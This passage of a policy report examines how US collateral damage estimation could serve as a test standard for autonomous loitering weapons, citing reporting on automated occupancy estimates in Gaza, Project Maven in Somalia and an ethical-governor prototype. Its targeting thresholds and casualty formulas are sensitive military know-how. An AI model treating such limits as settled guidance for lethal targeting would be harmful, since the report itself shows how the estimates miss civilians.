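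The weapon would leave many lawful targets unattacked. Sari says this option severely limits the weapon's military usefulness, and that avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding risk to civilians. Almost any attack near a road or power line might have to stop. The condition also doesn't prevent a weapon from using its warhead on a tank that no longer matters.

### Which steps have nobody to do them?

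The table sets out how the steps divide between people and the loitering weapon when there is no link between them.

| Step | People before launch | Weapon in flight | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Approve tanks as a type and set the required confidence | Match an object to the type | Check the match independently |
| Confirm that it is lawful | Confirm that the rules permit attacks on enemy tanks in this area | Apply any programmed exceptions | Judge an unforeseen situation, such as an unusual attempt to surrender |
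| Examine the surroundings | Mark known houses, schools and refineries | Look for people and vehicles | Find people who are neither on the map nor visible |
| Choose a weapon and method | Choose the warhead | Choose the time and direction of attack | Substitute a smaller warhead |
| Estimate casualties | Supply population densities | Apply them at the place of attack | Correct them with new local knowledge |
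| Approve the strike | Approve the mission and its limits | Refuse attacks outside those limits | Approve this particular attack |
| Judge whether harm is excessive | Rule out foreseeable cases | Break off if there is a collateral concern | Weigh this target's value against the harm |

To spare civilians, an analyst in an operations centre can recommend a smaller bomb, another aircraft or a delay fuze. A loitering weapon has already left with one warhead, so it can only change how and when it attacks, or not attack (see the row on choosing a weapon). A planner should therefore choose the warhead for the most crowded place where the weapon may strike, rather than for the average place in the search area.

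Restoring the link would let people do most of the tasks in the last column. The weapon would have to send them enough images to judge the target and its surroundings, then wait for their answer.

### Drawing the radius around civilians

The best available way to handle the search area is to use the rules on moving targets, which let an analyst draw the radius around collateral objects along the route instead of around the target.

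The same method can cover the whole search area. Before launch, an analyst draws a 200-metre circle around every house, school and other collateral object on the map. The weapon may attack a tank only outside the circles. If $S$ is the search area, $m_i$ is the position of mapped object $i$ and $R_i$ is its radius, the permitted area is

$$S_{\text{permitted}} = \{x \in S : \lVert x - m_i \rVert \ge R_i \text{ for every mapped object } i\},$$

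where $x$ is the target's position when the weapon explodes. For a large building, the analyst would measure from the outline instead of a point.

This lets a certified analyst do the work without knowing which tank the weapon will find. The weapon only has to compare a position with a map, not recognise a school from the air. The tester still has a margin in metres. If the required distance is 200 metres, a tank 260 metres from the nearest mapped house has a margin of +60 metres, and one 150 metres away has a margin of −50 metres.

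How much of the search area remains depends on the number of houses. If $N$ houses stand at random in an area $A$, the clear share is roughly

$$e^{-N\pi R^2/A}.$$

If houses are scattered at random over 100 square kilometres and each rules out attacks within 200 metres, 40 farmhouses leave about 95 percent of the area open to attack, 800 houses leave about 37 percent and 5,000 leave about 0.2 percent. Houses usually cluster in villages, which leaves more ground open. The method is practical in thinly populated country but effectively bans attacks in a town.

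It also fits the ICRC's side of a legal dispute. As Sari describes it, the ICRC holds that when people activate the weapon, they must assess every strike it could make throughout the area and period of its search. Sari replies that they cannot fully verify a target the weapon has not yet found, so the duty continues after launch. Under the ICRC's view, a tester should fail a launch if the worst strike it permits would be unlawful, and the circles are enough to check this for everything on the map. Under Sari's view, the tester should also check the actual target and scene of each attack the weapon makes.

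The 2015 text permits this method only for moving targets, on an expected or possible route. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders explore new ways to reduce harm, but an estimate cannot rest only on techniques that the instruction does not expressly authorise. An official test would therefore need the Joint Chiefs' approval to extend the circles to a search area, as well as an allowance for navigation errors. If jamming could put the weapon's recorded position off by 150 metres, the circles should extend 150 metres further, or the weapon should hold fire until its recorded position is accurate.

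The method fails for civilians who are not on the map. Suppose a tank is on a road 2,000 metres from the nearest house, and a bus full of civilians is 30 metres behind it. The margin calculated from the map is 2,000 − 200 = +1,800 metres, but the real margin is 30 − 200 = −170 metres. The strike could kill everyone on the bus, yet the method would rank it among the safest in the search area.

More detailed maps cannot solve this, because the missing people are often moving. The circles also direct the weapon's attacks to roads and open country, where maps give the least information about who is present. They show houses but not farm workers, traffic, families fleeing a battle, or civilian tents pitched after the last image.

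An analyst can reduce the problem by drawing circles around every habitable building unless there is good evidence that only the enemy uses it. This rule would have put circles around the abandoned houses at Hawija where displaced families were living. To protect people in the open, the weapon would also need to search the surroundings with its own sensors and hold fire if it found anyone. This check should add restrictions but never cancel a circle on the map. A test would then concentrate on scenes where the map shows no circles but civilians are present.

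### Guns, drones and loitering weapons

CDE excludes direct-fire weapons because their main danger is the scatter of their rounds. The exclusion covers vehicle-mounted guns, aircraft cannon of up to 105 millimetres and 2.75-inch aircraft rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still expect forces to consider the law of war when they use these weapons. A human gunner can check the line of fire and decide whether to shoot.

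Because of the exclusion, no CDE distance rule applies to an autonomous vehicle's machine gun, so the vehicle could fire across a busy street without violating one. A tester could borrow the method for artillery, which measures the radius from the edge of the zone where the shells will land. For a gun, the zone should include the ground behind the target, because bullets that miss may travel more than a kilometre. A long strip would represent this danger better than a circle. The tester would have to calculate the strip from the gun's accuracy and range, and the result would not be an accredited CDE radius.

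The exclusion does not appear to cover bombs and missiles from armed drones. Manes (2010), a court declaration, quotes a letter in which a Defense Department lawyer wrote that, generally speaking, "weapons fired by drones are treated identically to weapons fired by other ...". The Field Artillery Association article on armed drones also discusses their strikes under the collateral damage method. A guided bomb therefore needs an estimate whether or not the aircraft has a pilot aboard, but a small cannon on a drone would presumably be exempt.

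No public source found for this report settles how CDE classifies loitering weapons. One could argue that a small one is a direct-fire weapon, because it flies straight at a target its camera can see and its warhead may be no bigger than an exempt rocket's. The argument for treating it as a precision-guided weapon is stronger. It delivers one explosive warhead, so the danger comes from the explosion and not from a spread of rounds. The public description of the radius tables also includes a category for ground-launched guided weapons with a single warhead.

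Pentagon policy on autonomy does not settle whether loitering weapons need a collateral damage estimate. The directive, which Scharre (2023) reproduces with commentary, covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", but only to determine which weapons need review under that policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that would also treat target-selection software as part of a weapon system. Even under that definition, the radius used in the estimate would have to come from the bomb or missile that the system delivers. Until an official source says otherwise, a tester should require an estimate for loitering weapons, because a developer could otherwise avoid the standard by calling the weapon direct fire.

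CDE is also unsuitable for live-fire training because its wartime limits accept more risk than the military allows in peacetime. For the same reason, testers who fire real warheads on a range should not use CDE radii to protect their staff. They can use CDE to score harm to the simulated civilians and range-safety rules to protect the real people nearby.

### Is an imperfect limit better than none?

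Supporters of using CDE despite these gaps can argue that an imperfect accredited limit is better than none. Without one, each developer would choose its own safe distance and decide for itself when failing to meet it was acceptable. Commanders already use the CDE radii, and a government test team can obtain them. None of the other approaches discussed here would remove every error about civilians either, and a weapon that fails to account for a house on its own map is clearly unfit for use.

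The reply is right about failures. Suppose the radius is 200 metres and nobody has approved a high call. If the loitering weapon attacks a tank 150 metres from a mapped house, it has broken a limit that a human team would have to respect, even if the map has gaps. Such a test could find software that misreads coordinates, ignores an expiry time or changes to a more dangerous fuze.

A pass on this test is much weaker evidence than a failure. The accreditation covers radius tables and estimation tools for a procedure in which people have already identified the target, not for a weapon that uses the same radii to search 100 square kilometres. A pass might still persuade a commander that the weapon is safe around civilians and can be launched over a busier area than anyone would have chosen without the test. In that case, an imperfect limit could put civilians at more risk than no limit.

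Developers may also design only for what the test measures. The planners at Hawija adjusted their attack to satisfy the model, and a developer could similarly perfect the weapon's map checks but neglect its ability to detect a bus. A test that uses CDE should therefore also measure how well the weapon identifies targets and accounts for civilians missing from the map, and a good score on mapped distances should not make up for a bad score on either.

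## What happens when a machine makes the estimate?

Software can contribute to collateral damage estimation in three ways. It can draw the radii and fill in the worksheet while an analyst supplies and checks the facts. It can produce the whole estimate and leave a person to approve the strike. Or a weapon can act on its own estimate without anyone's approval. The American military openly uses software as an analyst's aid. Israeli officers have described automated estimates in Gaza that nobody checked against the actual building. The best-known public design for a weapon that acts on its own estimate is a research prototype from 2009.

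### Software as an aid

The main American program is DCiDE, short for Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation. It runs inside a targeting program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 report, the engine lets a user locate a target, choose a weapon, measure precise coordinates, estimate collateral damage and produce the graphics.

Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is not "an algorithm or computer program", and that tools such as DCiDE need direct input from trained analysts. A program can measure distances, look up radii and multiply the figures on the worksheet. An analyst still has to determine what each building is for, what it is made of and whether anyone is inside. The software therefore prevents arithmetic errors, but it cannot correct an analyst who has marked an inhabited building as derelict.

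The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course includes a one-hour introduction to automation, which is not required for qualification because the software available differs between schools. Students therefore learn the method without relying on the program, which should help them notice when it gives an implausible result. The 2015 rules also require them to show that they can use their own unit's tools before they make real estimates.

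The munitions group must validate the radius tools and accredit software that estimates shielding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain in a footnote that common line-of-sight software may not accurately reproduce the effects of a weapon and its fuze. For example, a wall that hides a house from view may not protect it from blast.

These checks cover the weapon's effects but not who is nearby. The Joint Staff oversees the population tables to standardise how agencies produce and use them, but the figure for a particular house can still be wrong.

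The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it saw no need for statistics on how well these tools perform in operations, despite the 2010 call to check them against real-world data.

Newer software does more than calculate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration in which a program combined data from several sources to assess whether civilians were in or next to a proposed target. Analysts used to make that assessment themselves. The software's appeal is speed. David Deptula, a retired general, recalled planners saying in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

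### Automated estimates in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and they described software that estimated how many civilians were in a suspect's home. The software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a home that normally held ten.

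The officers said that the army did not watch the homes to check these figures, although it had done so in earlier operations. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

In December 2024, the New York Times described a similar method in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They found that the Israeli army relied on a crude statistical model, which estimated how many people remained in a neighbourhood mainly from mobile-phone activity there. Phones are a poor guide where electricity is unreliable, because the model misses families who can't charge them.

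A model can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still be badly wrong about one house. Suppose ten homes each held ten people before the war, and half of the 100 residents have left. The model estimates five people per home, which gives the correct total of 50. But if the remaining residents have crowded into two homes for safety, with 25 people in each, the other eight are empty. An officer relying on the model would expect bombing one of the occupied homes to endanger five people, when it would endanger 25.

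The size of the error matters because officers compared the estimates with limits. According to the Times, an order on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources gave a limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant and said the army had accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. Under a limit of 20, officers could approve a strike on the crowded house in the example because the estimate was five, even though the true number was 25.

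The army disputed much of this. In response to Abraham's article, it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it assessed military advantage and expected harm for each strike individually, using various methods to estimate the harm. It told the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had continued to act lawfully.

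Both investigations rely heavily on unnamed sources, but two separate sets of interviews produced accounts of the same basic technique. That is good evidence that the army scaled down its occupancy estimates by neighbourhood. Neither investigation measured the model's error over a sample of strikes, so they don't show how often the estimates were wrong.

### Project Maven in Somalia

The other recent evidence concerns software that finds targets. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses methods including computer vision to detect people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. It therefore affects the identification that comes before a collateral damage estimate, not the estimate itself.

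*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of civilian harm in Somalia for Airwars, compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Maven arrived that month at an air base used by American special forces, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, and dividing them gives the last row below.

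| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, but the number of strikes also rose. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The growth in strikes thus accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

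The comparison cannot show that it did. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for all 24 months afterwards. The government also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors.

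The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including strikes may attribute other forces' attacks to the United States. The two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary from 2025, gives a low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate counts only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting, so the analysis probably includes incidents with weaker sourcing, unless Airwars has since revised its data. American forces had confirmed only five deaths.

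A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, but Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

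The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, with a subheading that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The subheading is fair, but the figures don't rule out a reduction either, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement in accuracy. Palantir, which took over from Google as a main contractor, replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

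In 2019, while American forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor later said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. If his account is true, nobody established who was in the vehicle before the attack.

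### The ethical governor

In Gaza and at Barisha, a person still approved the attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software for a weapon that would decide for itself. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They took the name from the governor on a steam engine, a device that keeps the engine from running too fast. Their software sits between the weapon's ordinary controls and its trigger, and works roughly as follows:

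1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor collects the available information about the target, its surroundings and the mission.
3. It checks the attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the weapon's orders require the attack. If they do not, the governor blocks it.
5. It searches combinations of weapon, aiming pattern and release position for one that is likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.
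6. It permits the attack only if the remaining damage is acceptable for a target of that military importance.

The fifth step resembles Levels 2 to 4 of CDE, except that the governor searches for the least harmful option instead of stopping at the first acceptable one. The sixth step goes further than CDE because the machine itself compares harm with military importance. People have to supply that importance, rather than the governor working it out from the course of the battle, and they also have to supply the amount of damage that each level of importance can justify.

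The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scene, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was protected. The researchers modelled this scene on a 2006 case in Afghanistan, when American forces held their fire at a suspected Taliban funeral. In another scene, the drone met an enemy convoy where its orders required an attack. The governor chose a weapon and release position, then allowed the drone to fire.

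These demonstrations tested whether the software reached the intended decision when given correct information. They did not test whether it could recognise a cemetery or a fighter through a camera, because the simulation supplied those labels. A few prepared scenes also could not show how often the governor would fail if the map were old or a family were hiding near the convoy. The prototype showed that a computer can enforce written limits on an attack, but not whether a weapon could reliably obtain the facts needed to apply them.

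### Is estimating harm the same as judging it?

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that Arkin's governor could not satisfy the law's rule on proportionality. According to the report, deciding whether harm is excessive requires human judgement about the circumstances of each attack as well as a balancing of quantities, and no programmer could anticipate every situation that a weapon might meet.

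In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (February 2013), Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, pointed out that the military already used CDE to estimate harm to civilians. He saw no reason why a weapon could not perform a similar analysis, since the analysis draws on measurable factors.

Schmitt did not argue that this would settle proportionality. The article describes CDE as a policy tool that determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. It also says machines are unlikely, in the near future, to make sound assessments of military advantage on their own, because that advantage changes as the battle develops.

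The two sides therefore agree that a casualty estimate alone cannot show that an attack is lawful, and that military advantage depends on context. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, similarly distinguished the "easy" proportionality problem of choosing a weapon that minimises collateral damage from the "hard" one of deciding whether to use lethal force at all.

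They disagree about whether people can decide in advance how much collateral damage is acceptable. Schmitt proposed that commanders set a maximum level for each type of target before launch. They could choose a cautious figure and adjust it as the battle changed. The weapon would then only have to compare its estimate with that figure, and people would still make the judgement about value.

Two tanks of the same type can differ greatly in value. One may be about to fire on a platoon, while another has broken down far behind the front. A limit of two civilian casualties might be reasonable for the first but is excessive for the second, because destroying it gains almost nothing. A lower limit reduces this problem, but any limit above zero will be too high for some tanks. Schmitt's proposal works best where the weapon can recognise the circumstances that make a target valuable, or where a commander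 can keep changing the limit. For a loitering weapon out of contact, the proposal comes close to the rule of attacking only when there is no collateral concern.

AI has improved a lot since 2013, so predictions from that time about what machines cannot do are weak evidence today. Better software could produce better casualty estimates and perhaps better forecasts of military advantage. But it would not settle how many civilian casualties a given military advantage would justify, which reasonable commanders also disagree about.

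### When the weapon and the test share an error

Testers can check an automated estimate only if they have some other way of knowing the answer. Suppose a weapon attacks only when its own casualty estimate $\hat{C}$ is no higher than the limit $N$, and the tester uses the same estimate to check

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,E \rightarrow \hat{C} \le N\,],$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $E$ means that the weapon attacks. As long as the software carries out its own instruction, this test cannot fail. The weapon would pass even if every estimate were wrong.

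In the earlier example, the population table put 12 people at night in the house 25 metres from the weapons store. Suppose the weapon's software assumes that half of them have left, as in the method reported from Gaza. That leaves six people, and multiplying by the casualty factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.5, which rounds up to 2. If the limit is 2, the weapon attacks. But if 40 people are actually sheltering in the house, the same formula gives an estimate of 10.

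If the tester fills the simulated house using the weapon's own database, the house contains six people and the weapon passes. If the tester instead puts 40 people there, based on a separate count, the attack exceeds the limit by eight. The weapon behaves the same way in both tests, but only the second reveals that its population data are wrong.

Separate programs do not solve the problem if they use the same data. Let $p$ be the probability that the weapon's estimate misses a crowded house, $q$ the probability that the tester's estimate misses it, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. The probability that both miss it is

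$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

A second estimate catches fewer errors when it relies on the same data as the first. If two estimators each miss 10 percent of crowded houses and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1 percent of crowded houses. If they share a database and always make the same errors, the figure is 10 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because two companies adjusted the same old census in different ways, it is 5.5 percent.

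Which parts of a test must be independent of the weapon depends on what the tester wants to find out. To check whether the weapon applies the official radii properly, the tester must use the same radii. That test shows whether the software follows the procedure, but not whether the radii are long enough.

| What the tester wants to know | What the weapon and test can share | What must be independent |
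|---|---|---|
| Does the software apply the rules correctly? | Official radii and population tables | The program that checks the result |
| Are the radii long enough? | Weapon and fuze settings | Weapon trials that did not shape the tables |
| Are the occupancy estimates right? | Building outlines | Counts of people made on the ground |
| Does the weapon recognise its targets? | The list of permitted target types | New images, with labels confirmed on the ground |

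The munitions group's tests with buried weapons already supply much of the data needed for the radii. The group uses these data both to develop its prediction methods and to validate them, but DOT&E's public report does not specify whether the group sets some explosions aside for validation. The group should do so, because a formula usually fits the trials that produced it better than it fits new ones.

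Occupancy is harder to check. The munitions group also runs a repository called JBAR, which collects mission reports, weapon data and video from strikes, partly to validate its tools. These records could help to show where weapons landed and what they destroyed, but they are a weak check on who was indoors. The video comes from the same kind of aerial camera that missed people before the strike. Neither the planner nor the reviewer can see through a roof with it, so even when they agree, both may have missed the same people.

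Independent counts would have to come from people in the area, such as local census workers, aid agencies that register displaced families, or investigators who interview survivors. The sample of buildings should include some that nobody attacked, and the tester should choose it before seeing the software's estimates.

Suppose investigators visit 200 houses, chosen at random from those the software listed as empty, and find people living in 20 of them. The error rate is then about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15 percent. In the simulation, the tester can put families of the sizes the investigators found into about one in ten of the "empty" houses. The weapon's developer should not learn which houses are occupied.

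Such a survey is rarely possible in territory that an enemy controls. Investigators can sometimes conduct one afterwards, as Khan and Gopal did in northern Iraq, but residents may have moved again by then and survivors may misremember dates. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to another. A tester without local counts should therefore try several patterns of shelter, including one where everyone on a street gathers in one house, and report how the weapon performs under each.

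## Do current weapon-testing rules require such a standard?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons does not require testers to use CDE. It calls for realistic tests and counts unacceptable collateral damage as a failure, but it sets no limit on civilian harm and names no method for estimating it. Officials could add such a standard under their existing powers, but they would need an organisation with enough staff, and enough independence from the weapon's buyers, to keep the standard up to date.

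### What the 2023 directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the military to test an autonomous weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected and that failures will be rare and limited. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

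Testers can turn the limits on time and area into failure conditions. The loitering weapon in the earlier example had two hours to search an area 10 kilometres square, so an attack after two hours and one minute, or 50 metres outside the boundary, would fail the test. Because that weapon has no link to its operators, it cannot receive new instructions and has to stop when it reaches either limit.

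Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials check that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". At the second, they check that the tests were realistic and suited to the possible consequences of a mistaken attack.

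Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The loitering weapon would need it because its operators chose only a type of target. Under the directive, a particular model of tank does not count as a "specific target group" selected by an operator.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not affect the directive's testing rules, which apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. A civilian-harm standard would therefore cover more weapons if it were part of the testing rules than if only the senior reviewers applied it.

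A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those officials approved. A tank-hunting weapon approved for empty desert would probably need another review before a commander could use it near towns, where far more of the vehicles it identifies as tanks might be civilian.

### Unacceptable collateral damage, without a number

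The directive's closest link to CDE is its glossary definition of "unintended engagement", which includes attacks that cause "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon can therefore hit the right tank and still fail because of the harm it does to people nearby.

The glossary gives no number for "unacceptable", and the directive's list of references omits the CDE instruction. This makes testing difficult because rules of engagement and a commander's intent usually apply to a particular operation, and engineers may finish testing a weapon years before anyone knows where it will be used. They could test it under several assumed sets of rules, such as the casualty cut-offs of 0, 2 and 30 in the weapons store example, and report which ones it complied with. A commander could then rule out the weapon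 for an operation with stricter limits than it had met in testing.

The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so a weapon cannot satisfy the policy by never attacking. The earlier requirement that the weapon destroy an isolated, lawful target in time would check that it attacks when it should.

Several officials could supply the missing numbers. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for realistic operational tests, and the department's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. A rule based on CDE would fit into detailed guidance such as the department's December 2024 manual on operational and live-fire testing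 of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

DOT&E has had fewer people for such work since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46, about half the previous number. The office approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight, so it might not review the plan for a small, cheap drone. The service that buys the drone would still have to test it, but possibly nobody outside that service would check whether the simulated civilians were realistic.

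### A directive under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, requires an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed review cycle. No public text of an updated directive has turned up, so the requirements described here are those of 2023. Officials could use the annual reviews to add a test standard or to weaken the existing requirements.

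Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a hurried rewrite could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version compressed testing. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on these weapons, had its own civilian-harm staff for development and testing. Such staff matter for a simulated test because somebody has to decide where the civilians are and how they behave. An engineer who has never studied a bombed town might spread families evenly among their houses instead of crowding 50 people into one.

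The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Analysts estimate collateral damage in the same phase as they choose weapons, so the change would probably bring automated estimates under the directive even where a person approves the strike. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Software that replaces several of them removes some of those checks.

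### Proposed benchmarks

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several Senate bills introduced in May and June 2026. Most require testing, but the broader ones do not specify what to test, who should do it or what result would be good enough. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill goes further and would require proof that AI systems used in attacks make errors no more often than trained human operators. Senator Adam Schiff's also goes further and would require tests in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence.

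Testers can apply Slotkin's benchmark fairly easily to target recognition. In early tests of the Maven targeting software, cited by Just Security, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, so it would have failed. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 percent. These results are old and are a poor guide to current software, but they show that testers can make the comparison and that they have to account for weather.

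There is no such human figure for harm to civilians, because the military had not systematically compared its estimates with the casualties that followed. A tester could produce one by giving certified analysts the same simulated scenes as the weapon, but this would take many scenes. If the analysts broke the core requirement in 10 of 500 scenes and the weapon in 15, their error rates would be 2 and 3 percent. The standard error of that one-point difference is itself about one percentage point, so the weapon's worse result could easily be due to chance.

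Matching human performance might also be too low a standard. Human teams overlooked the families at Tokhar and Hawija, and a weapon that overlooked such families equally often would meet Slotkin's benchmark. Schiff's requirement would help, because a test with a realistic civilian presence has to include unpredictable passers-by, whom CDE leaves out. The two proposals work better together, and better still with a fixed limit that does not depend on human performance.

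ASIMOV, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 2024, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Such a measure could complement CDE, which can show that a weapon broke a rule but not how hard the rule was to follow. Passing 300 scenes of lone tanks in a desert shows much less than passing 300 scenes in villages, and a difficulty score would let testers report this. But it would not replace a failure condition, because somebody would still have to decide which attacks were unacceptable in the difficult scenes.

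Lawmakers could also ask the Pentagon what standard it uses. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. For testing, the most informative question would be which simulated result would stop a weapon from entering service. An answer would show whether the department has a working definition of "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", even if the number itself is secret.

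### Why most of the test has to be simulated

The Joint Chiefs of Staff excluded live-fire training, on a range or elsewhere, from the CDE instruction because its wartime limits accept more risk than peacetime safety rules allow. This exclusion is for training and does not rule out every live test of a weapon. A team could fire at a target beside a mock village and use CDE to judge the strike point the weapon selected. But the village would have to be empty, since a person just outside the CDE radius may still face almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

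Testers can include real people if they remove the warhead. Role-players could walk and drive around a mock village while the weapon flew overhead and recorded where it would have attacked. Such a trial would show whether the sensors could pick out a family under a market awning, and it might satisfy Schiff's requirement. It would also be slow, because it takes about 300 independent runs without a violation to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, as calculated earlier, and each run would need an aircraft, a crew and a new arrangement of role-players throughout the village.

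The practical approach is to search for violations in simulation and use a smaller number of field trials to check the simulator. If the weapon recognises 95 percent of simulated pedestrians but only 70 percent of the role-players in the field trials, the simulated images are too easy to recognise, so the simulation results are too favourable.

Under the directive, software changes made after a weapon's first operational tests need further testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The department already wants testers to use automated tools, including simulation, for this whenever feasible. A library of CDE scenes would suit this well. If an update makes the software better at recognising tanks but worse at noticing buses, testers can catch this by running the same scenes before the update reaches any weapon in the field.

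### Who could own the standard?

Under the 2015 rules, the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, known as J-2, leads changes to the CDE instruction. J-2's targeting division writes the policy and oversees development of automated tools, so that the software, training and rules stay consistent. J-2, the munitions group and the Joint Targeting School know CDE best, but the instruction does not assign them to test autonomous weapons.

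A working group supports the senior reviewers of autonomous weapons. Its Joint Staff members are the chairman's legal counsel and representatives of the directorates for strategy, communications and force structure. J-2, the office responsible for estimating civilian harm, has no seat, even though the group helps decide whether a weapon's design accounts for risks to civilians. Adding a J-2 representative would be a small change to make when the Pentagon updates the directive.

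DOT&E could connect the two sides, because it has a seat on the working group and reports on the munitions group every year. A sensible division of work would have J-2 settle what the rules mean in a test, such as which building an analyst should use at Level 4. The munitions group would supply the radii and validate the program that checks each run. DOT&E would set the pass marks and keep some scenes hidden from developers. The organisation buying the weapon should do none of this, because it has a strong interest in getting the weapon into service on time.

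The owner would also have to update the standard when the munitions group updates the radius tables. If testers have kept the record of each run, they can recalculate the margins by computer in minutes using the new table. But if the weapon carries the table in its software, the developer must load the new values and the testers must rerun the scenes, because the weapon may choose different attacks.

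### Fewer people working on civilian harm

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence could have helped write realistic scenes. Established in 2023, it studied civilian harm and trained staff from the combatant commands. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. Two defence officials said that it still had nine in July 2026, and that they could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

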